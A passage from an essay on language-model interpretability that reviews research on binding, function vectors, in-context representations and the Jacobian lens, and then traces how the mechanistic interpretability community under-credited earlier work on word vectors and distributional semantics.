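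The rule is simple, and a program could apply it by keeping a small co-occurrence table of which word followed which in the current text. The new finding is that a network learns to collect such statistics from a prompt and use them immediately.

### Attaching names to places

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a close relative of the sentence about Ann and Bob. Their prompts state that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then ask where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds matching tags to *Alice* and *France*, and a different matching pair to *Bob* and *Thailand*:

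activation of *France* = content of *France* + tag for the first pair

To isolate the tags, they averaged the activations for the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first, so that the countries themselves cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange the tags. They did the same for the names. These are the accuracies for LLaMA-30B, scored against the original text:

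| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of tags makes the model place Alice in Bangkok, and swapping both makes it place her in Paris again. The second result is especially convincing because two edits that only damaged the activations would not cancel out.

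The tags also work across tasks to some extent. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and added replacements estimated from other material. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit, 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with tags from biographies. With random vectors, accuracy was at chance, about one in three. The model used a different mechanism for one question-answering format.

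*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the part of the activation relevant to binding mainly encodes the order in which items appear. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models and ten tasks and found that models can use order to look up the first and last items in a long list, but that it becomes unreliable in the middle. The models also look up an item through its partner, or through a more direct pointer to the item itself.

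The tags are found by taking the familiar difference of averages, but they have no counterpart in a static vector, because "second person mentioned" is not a property of the word *Bob*.

### A task as a vector

Given the examples "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", most language models continue with *late*. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task in such a prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) sets out how to extract it:

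1. Run many prompts for the task and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the examples in the prompts, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert one head's average at a time into the shuffled prompts and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
4. Add up the averages for the heads with the largest effects.

The sum is the function vector. Adding it to the last token of a prompt with no examples makes the model perform the task, in ordinary prose as well as in lists.

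Adding a function vector resembles the step from *man* to *woman* in word2vec, but antonyms show that the two can't be the same operation. If *hot* + d = *cold* and *cold* + d = *hot*, then 2d = 0, so no single displacement can map each word to the other. A function vector for antonyms must instead select an operation that later layers carry out. The contrast is weaker for tasks such as country to capital, where a displacement might be enough.

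Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about what kind of word the answer should be, but that this information is not enough to rebuild them. Some can be added together to trigger a combined task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) used the method again on six tasks in Gemma-2-2B and GPT-J-6B. But the method may not work everywhere. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only when taken from key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and that they failed to transfer tasks this way in Gemma 3.

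### A map learned from one prompt

The maps and circles in language models largely reflect statistics of the training text. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Core Francisco Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt alone could produce such a structure. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as *apple*, *sand* and *opera*, at random on a 4 × 4 grid. The prompt was a long list of these words generated by a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. Once the list was long enough, Llama-3.1-8B gave most of its probability to valid neighbours of the last word. When they averaged the activations for each word and plotted the top two principal components, the words formed a grid.

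They then arranged the days of the week around a ring in a scrambled order. The usual circle of days remained in the first two components, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The predictions followed the scrambled ring once the prompt was long enough.

To track the map as the prompt grew, they added up the squared distances between neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbours i and j

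E reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations and that this allows it to do the task.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Every pair of consecutive words in a random walk is a pair of neighbours, so copying whatever followed *apple* earlier always gives a valid answer. Removing attention heads from the same model had these approximate effects:

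| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not shown |
| 32 top induction heads | 0.40 | Still there |
| 32 top previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

Without the induction heads, the map remains but accuracy falls by more than half, so the map alone is not enough for the task. The map comes from the previous-token heads, which mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, this gives the word plus the average of its neighbours. Doing this once to 16 random vectors produced a grid.

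This is distributional semantics on the scale of a single prompt, since each word's position comes from the words that appear near it there. Random walks were already used this way in 2014, when Bryan Perozzi and colleagues' DeepWalk generated them on networks of people, treated the walks as sentences and applied word2vec's training method to get a vector for each person. A language model does something similar as it processes a prompt, without further training, and in both cases the geometry comes from which items appear near each other.

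The simple account does not explain why the grid appears only late in the prompt, since previous-token heads are active from the start. Copying pairs also cannot explain a result in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), where the walk took place on a hidden grid and each position showed one of four words at random. Some valid word pairs were withheld from the prompt, and the model predicted them anyway. This result does not rule out word statistics in general, because LSA makes a similar inference when it matches *human* with *user*, which never co-occur but share neighbours.

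Models also have trouble using these maps for anything else, as the title of *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) indicates. Demonstrations can help. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 models had to name the word two steps to the right of a given one. They did much better with demonstrations that included both a random walk and matching answers than with either alone. But shuffling the walk in the final question reduced their accuracy only slightly, which suggests much of the useful information came from the demonstrations.

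### Counting characters to break a line

In text with a fixed line width, a writer has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. If the limit is 40 characters and the line already has 36, *harbour* has to go on the next line. A language model receives tokens rather than characters, yet it can learn to do this. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

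The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and represents the total as a position along a curve. Attention heads then "twist" this curve to estimate the distance to the edge of the line. A circle gives a simplified picture of how that could work. Put the current count at angle a and the line width at angle b, and turn the second point back by a fixed angle δ. The dot product of the two points is

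cos(a − b + δ)

which is largest when the count is exactly δ short of the width. Heads with different values of δ can therefore measure different amounts of remaining space.

Finally, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions. In the plane they form, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it is too long, so a linear rule can decide whether to start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account with interventions and also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the model's count.

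Word vectors already represent months and years along curves, but a running count such as "36 characters so far" is not a word and has no row in a co-occurrence table. Static vectors could encode word lengths, and adding these would give a total, but a further computation would have to restart the total at each line break and compare it with the line width. The precedents for this finding come from interpretability research. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2015 and 2016 that found individual neurons tracking line length, quotation marks and brackets in recurrent networks.

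How closely the model depends on the exact shape is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a model's activations on this task, and the helix accounted for only 18 percent of their variance over counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix's directions at one layer made little difference at normal line widths but increased errors on wider lines.

### From *spider* to *eight*

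In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influence which others as a model processes one prompt. In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to *Austin*. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to *Sacramento*.

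The right answer alone would be poor evidence that the model takes two steps, because *Austin* often appears near *Dallas*, *state* and *capital*, so averaged word vectors might well produce it. The replacement experiment is much better evidence, because the answer changes even though the prompt still mentions Dallas.

The strongest result of 2026 extends this test to many prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers computed the average effect of a small change in the activation h on the model's final activations, at the current token and later ones, over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens then scores each word y by

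g(y) · (J h)

where g(y) is the word's output vector. The score shows how strongly the activation disposes the model to produce that word at some point, even if it never does. At each layer, the lens therefore assigns one fixed direction to each word, much as a static model does. But which directions are active depends on the whole prompt, and later layers can act on them.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word *spider* appears in the lens partway through the layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping only the activation's components along the *spider* and *ant* directions changes the answer to 6. The researchers repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, with a replacement chosen at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's first choice 54 percent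 of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

As with word vectors, the direction for *ant* could already contain part of the direction for *six*, because the two words occur together. The researchers checked for this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the layers, as expected if the model first works out the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

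They also built a separate probe for each intermediate concept and split it into the part that the lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed 61 percent of answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions. A probe can therefore capture most of the variance and still miss what most affects the model's answers.

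The lens can also show the steps of longer calculations. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens output in that order. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the most active lens directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero but left fluent speech and simple factual recall largely intact.

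The model does not use these directions to place line breaks. When it continued a passage with lines of 40 to 49 characters, no numbers appeared in the lens, and exchanging the directions for the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the length of one line, the model answered 46, but it answered 65 after the same exchange. Information about line length evidently reaches the output through different internal pathways depending on the task.

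The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it misses many cases. Replacing *France* with *China* changed the capital, the language and the continent as expected, but such replacements succeeded in only 76 of 192 tests across four categories, or 101 when the strength was doubled. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, accepts the central claims and calls the lens a useful but limited tool.

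### Fillers and roles in language models

McCoy and colleagues argue that networks learn tensor product representations without anyone designing them to. To test this, they choose a set of fillers and roles and fit the formula

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

to a network's vectors. They then give the network the formula's output in place of its own vectors and check whether it still produces the right answer.

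For small recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, this worked at least 99.98 percent of the time when the roles were positions counted from both ends. It failed when all letters had the same role, which amounts to a bag of words. But the bag of words worked well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. The method can therefore distinguish representations that encode position from those that don't.

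They also applied it to seven large language models, mostly using the activation at the full stop after a sentence. By editing the role of one word, which is impossible with an averaged word vector, they could make a model treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, go further and derive several familiar findings from the formula. If two lists differ only in having 5 instead of 1 in second place, everything else cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

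⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩ = W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂)

The difference is the same for any other pair of lists that differ by that change, which produces analogies. Zhang and McCoy also build probes, SAEs and patching experiments from the fitted formula, and these perform about as well as the usual versions. The formula accounts for over 90 percent of the variance in the sentence-embedding models they tested and over 60 percent in the language models.

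Much of this requires only addition. Suppose a sentence's vector is the sum of one vector for "*actor* as subject", one for "*see* as verb" and one for "*chef* as object". Analogies, probes and sparse features can all follow from this sum, even if the vectors for "*actor* as subject" and "*actor* as object" have nothing in common. The tensor product also requires those two vectors to share a filler, *actor*.

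A good fit does not always test this claim. The patching experiments used 82 words and three roles, with 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles, so W can assign any vector to each combination of word and role. Combinations left out of the fitting provide better evidence. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to sentences in which *scientist* was never the subject, and the formula still worked when *scientist* was the subject. Both studies also relied on roles chosen by hand, and Zhang and McCoy's sentences all follow a single template.

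The account fits some of the other findings less directly. Feng and Steinhardt's tags are added to content rather than multiplied with it, and Alice and France have separate activations, so the model doesn't need to pack both into one vector. *Attention as Binding* suggests a looser connection, in which attention recovers fillers from roles. A token's query specifies the role, and the model retrieves whatever content has a matching key. This describes induction heads quite well, but it is an interpretation rather than an experimental result.

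If the filler-role account holds, the format in which language models store who did what to whom was already described in 1990, in cognitive science rather than distributional semantics. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they describe the structure of the vectors, not how a network produces them. Their formula could represent *spider* in the role of the animal that spins webs, but it does not explain how the model identifies the spider or how later layers get from there to *eight*.

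## Evidence from citations and vocabulary: how the earlier work was remembered

Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2017. By 2024, sparse autoencoders were the dominant tool in interpretability research on language models. The later researchers may have built on the earlier work or reached the same idea independently, and their reference lists and vocabulary give some evidence about which.

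### Two communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that study the insides of language models. The older group came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text. Its members were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. ACL, the main NLP conference, added an interpretability track in 2020.

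The newer group calls its work *mechanistic interpretability*. Chris Olah coined the term for a series of posts about image-classification networks, which he and other OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. The approach was new in computer vision, but when several of these researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, the NLP group was already training probes, analysing attention and studying single neurons.

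The two groups had little contact. Until mid-2023, the newer group shared most of its results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some people in the wider AI alignment community opposed publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Popular guides for newcomers often started their language model reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022. In one influential guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two teams had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

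Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have both long published in the NLP community, take part of their evidence for the friction from a collection of social media posts. In one, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi said he was reminded of an example in a 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg. He allowed that language models probably do it much better, "but the ability is likely not new". Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer group with much of the field's popularity, and write that its discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier work on attention because it explained how pairs of heads interact.

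### Word vectors after the excitement

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, interest in word vectors "exploded" in NLP after word2vec appeared in 2013, and then faded. Some of the methods remained in use. Researchers compare the representations of two networks using methods descended from distributional semantics, and steering vectors clearly build on vector arithmetic.

Word2vec popularised several ways of interpreting word vectors but did not originate them. In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe trace these methods to earlier work in distributional semantics, including the city maps of Louwerse and Zwaan. They write that the earlier work relied on "Latent Semantic Allocation", a name that blends latent semantic analysis with latent Dirichlet allocation, the topic model. For this they cite Turney's paper on latent relational analysis, a third method. The slip is trivial, but it appears in a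 passage written to restore credit to that work. I take it as a small sign of how poorly the count-based models were remembered by then, even by people who defend the older literature.

### Counting a phrase

Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They found 2 new papers in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025 as of that December. They attribute the rise to the 2022 study of toy models by Elhage and others.

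The counts are good evidence that a label spread quickly, but they can't reliably date the idea because they miss every paper that describes a concept direction in other words. Turney and Littman, for example, computed a good–bad direction in 2003 without using the phrase. The search also picks up papers on other subjects. Pitz and colleagues used the phrase in 1976 for the hypothesis that people mentally place numbers along a line, and a 2001 paper used it for the way animals order stimuli.

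The counts also do not measure how much evidence has accumulated. Lee and colleagues sort part of this literature by how each paper uses the phrase. They list 11 papers with supporting examples, 6 with counterexamples, and nearly 40 that assume the hypothesis to justify using a linear tool such as a probe or an SAE. Yao and colleagues add that the phrase covers a family of hypotheses, so two of the 447 papers may be about different claims. Interpretability as a whole also grew in those years, and the counts do not show what share of its papers adopted the phrase.

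A new name can still affect what people read. A student who searches for this name will find only five papers from before 2023, three of them unrelated to language models, and won't be led to LSA.

### Whom a few papers credit

The passages on earlier work in four papers give more direct evidence, though the sample is very small. One paper is by Bricken and colleagues, and another is by Gurnee and Tegmark. The third is *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* by Park, Choe and Veitch, a 2023 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2024. The most recent is *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), on the mathematics of superposition.

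| Paper | Precedents credited in these passages | Oldest |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Louwerse and Zwaan; Louwerse and Benesh; Mikolov; Gupta; Konkol; Liétard | 2009 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Mikolov; Faruqui; Arora; Subramanian; Zhang; Panigrahi | 2013 |
| Park and colleagues | Mikolov; Pennington (GloVe); Arora | 2013 |
| *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* | Mikolov; Alain and Bengio (on probes) | 2013 |

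For works with three or more authors, the table names only the first. All four works acknowledge earlier research, so it would be unfair to accuse them all of being unaware of it. Bricken and colleagues write that they build on a "longer tradition" and credit Subramanian and colleagues with using a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark even cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh that recovered the map of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. The theorists cite their predecessors too. *All or None* (2024), on when two language models must share linear properties, cites Arora and colleagues as well as Allen and Hospedales.

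In three of the four papers, however, the history starts with Mikolov in 2013. Gurnee and Tegmark go back further, but they cite no paper on LSA itself, although Louwerse and Zwaan used LSA to make their newspaper maps. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, begins with neural networks of the 1960s and 1980s. It includes the linguist Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis to the internal states of a recurrent network as it read a sentence. The survey traces SAEs to decades of sparse coding, but its history is limited to networks and omits the count-based models.

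Probes come partly from distributional semantics. Barez and colleagues list *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, a 2015 study by Abhijeet Gupta and others, among the studies that popularised probes. Gurnee and Tegmark cite the same study as earlier work on geography, and cite Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper on neural networks for the probing method.

A paper can also cite earlier work without adopting its controls. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the study by Liétard and colleagues as the one most similar to their own, but they omit the word2vec baseline that study used. They dismissed the older maps as covering only "a few hundred well known cities" with fairly weak correlations. That description was accurate, but weak results on old data do not show how static vectors would perform on a new and much larger set of places.

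These papers are well known or close to the topic, not a random sample of the 447. Researchers may also take more care over related work in prominent papers than in most. A proper test would sample papers that use the phrase and count how many cite any research on word vectors, and how many of those cite anything from before 2013.

### Shorter memories in NLP

The older community has also been forgetting earlier work. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) collected the references of about 71,500 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. Cited papers were about six years old on average. Citations were most common one year after publication and then halved roughly every four years.

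The share of references to papers at least ten years old rose to about 30 percent in 2014 and then fell to about 17.5 percent in 2021, the lowest on record. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to deep learning and then to transformers. In a paper written in 2021, references that old are to work from 2011 or earlier, so papers cited less work from the period of the count-based models.

The fall in the share exaggerates the change, though, because reference lists grew by 42 percent between 2014 and 2021. A paper with 20 references in 2014 would have had about 6 old ones, while a comparable paper in 2021 would have had about 28 references, of which 5 were old. NLP researchers cited nearly as many old papers as before and many more new ones.

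Singh and colleagues define citational amnesia as failing to cite enough relevant good work from the past. They say that no count can detect it, because experts must judge what is "enough", "relevant" and "good". A paper on transformer training, for example, may have no reason to cite anything from 1997. Their data also end in 2021, just as the mechanistic group was turning to language models, and exclude the blogs and forums where the group published. The study is therefore evidence about the wider field in which word-vector research faded, but it cannot show whether the newcomers read less than anyone else.

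### Old problems under new names

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper accused safety-minded interpretability researchers of renaming older problems and so cutting themselves off from the people already working on them. His main example was superposition and *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Yoshua Bengio and others had studied "entangled" representations since 2012, and in 2016 Arora and colleagues had described polysemous words whose senses lie in superposition. Casper found that the influential papers of 2017 and 2020 on polysemantic neurons barely engaged with this literature, though he granted that Elhage and others did much better in 2022.

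Some readers replied that restating a problem in new terms can be productive. It was productive here if "superposition" separates things that "entanglement" ran together, and Bricken and colleagues give a reason to think it does. Research on disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as the space has dimensions and tries to line up each factor with one dimension. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so a model forced into that arrangement would have to drop some features and would perform worse. Researchers who expect superposition will leave the network alone and fit a large dictionary afterwards, rather than try to redesign the network as they would if they expected entanglement.

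This seems to answer Casper on Bengio, but not on Arora, whose dictionary already had far more directions than the vectors had dimensions.

Casper made a similar complaint about contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method that uses pairs of true and false statements to find a direction for truth in a model's activations. He would have called it contrastive probing. The name matters because critics had spent years studying how probes fail, and someone who does not know a method is a probe will not look for their warnings.

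### Rediscovery as evidence

One could also welcome the repetition. If two groups find the same thing without knowing of each other, neither group's expectations can have influenced the other, so their agreement is stronger evidence than an ordinary replication.

This defence is hard to combine with the previous one, because rediscoveries were not independent to the extent that authors knew and cited the precedents. The circle of months is a better case of independent discovery, since Engels and colleagues found it through a general search in language models before Karkada and colleagues derived it for word vectors.

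LSA and Llama-2 are very different models, so a map that appears in both is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. But both learned from text written by people who mention neighbouring cities together, so the agreement is evidence about that text. It adds little to the case that a language model has built a model of the world.

### Lessons learned twice

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that current research repeats both old findings and old debates, including the debate over correlation and causation. By 2016, critics of word vectors had noticed that an interesting property of the vectors may be unrelated to how well a program using them works. Interpretability researchers now make the same point about probes and SAE features, and have to confirm their findings by intervention.

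Another lesson concerns word frequency. David Mimno and Laure Thompson published an analysis in 2017 of the geometry of word vectors. As Saphra and Wiegreffe summarise it, the vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, and their positions depend heavily on how common the words are, not just on what they mean. This can make cosines misleading. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector reflects rarity and the second reflects whether the word is pleasant:

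- a rare pleasant word is at (3, 1)
- a rare unpleasant word is at (3, −1)
- a common pleasant word is at (−3, 1)

The two rare words have opposite meanings, but the cosine between them is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The cosine between the two pleasant words is (−9 + 1)/10 = −0.8. Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes the effect of frequency in a raw table of counts, but not here, because frequency changes the vector's direction.

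Landauer and Dumais met a version of this problem in 1997, when they could not tell whether LSA had ordered the digits by size or by frequency. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the criticism still applies to methods that compare neural network representations by similarity. The obvious precaution is to match words for frequency before interpreting the cosine similarity between them.

Researchers also had to relearn the need for simple baselines. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that a badly designed probe could appear to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Four years later, Bricken and colleagues got a similar result for SAEs. Their automated feature descriptions had a higher median score for a transformer with randomised weights than for the trained one, because the random network had more single-token features. They noted that this fits the hypothesis that the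 method learns features of the dataset rather than of the transformer.

That comparison was in an appendix. The trained model did better both with a human rater and on a separate test of the features' effects on the output, so there was some reason not to dwell on the comparison. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found the problem in much larger models and made it the title of a paper. The lesson therefore spread slowly even within the newer community, so the gap between the two groups cannot be the whole explanation.

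Work on geometry followed a similar pattern. The paper on categories and hierarchies by Park, Choe and colleagues won first prize at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* compared its results with those from random words and an untrained model only after the award.

### What the delay cost

The static baseline is the clearest case of a measurable delay. Liétard and colleagues compared language models with word2vec in 2021, Gurnee and Tegmark published their maps without such a comparison in 2023, and Barenholtz added it in 2026. The basic comparison required only a linear regression on vectors that anyone can download. For most of three years, people argued about whether the maps were evidence of a world model without knowing that static vectors would reach an R² of about 0.5 on the same places.

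SAEs involved larger sums of money. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²² operations. At 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that is about 175,000 chip-hours, which would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 at cloud prices of $1.20 to $2 an hour. AxBench, which showed how well the difference of averages competes with SAEs, came out the following year and was built in a few months on a small budget.

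Not all of that sum was wasted. Other researchers have used the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the later criticism needed large dictionaries to test. An earlier benchmark might have changed how people chose and tuned features rather than whether they trained SAEs. The loss is more likely in the work of people who took a good description score or a right angle as a sign that their approach was sound, and nobody has counted how many did.
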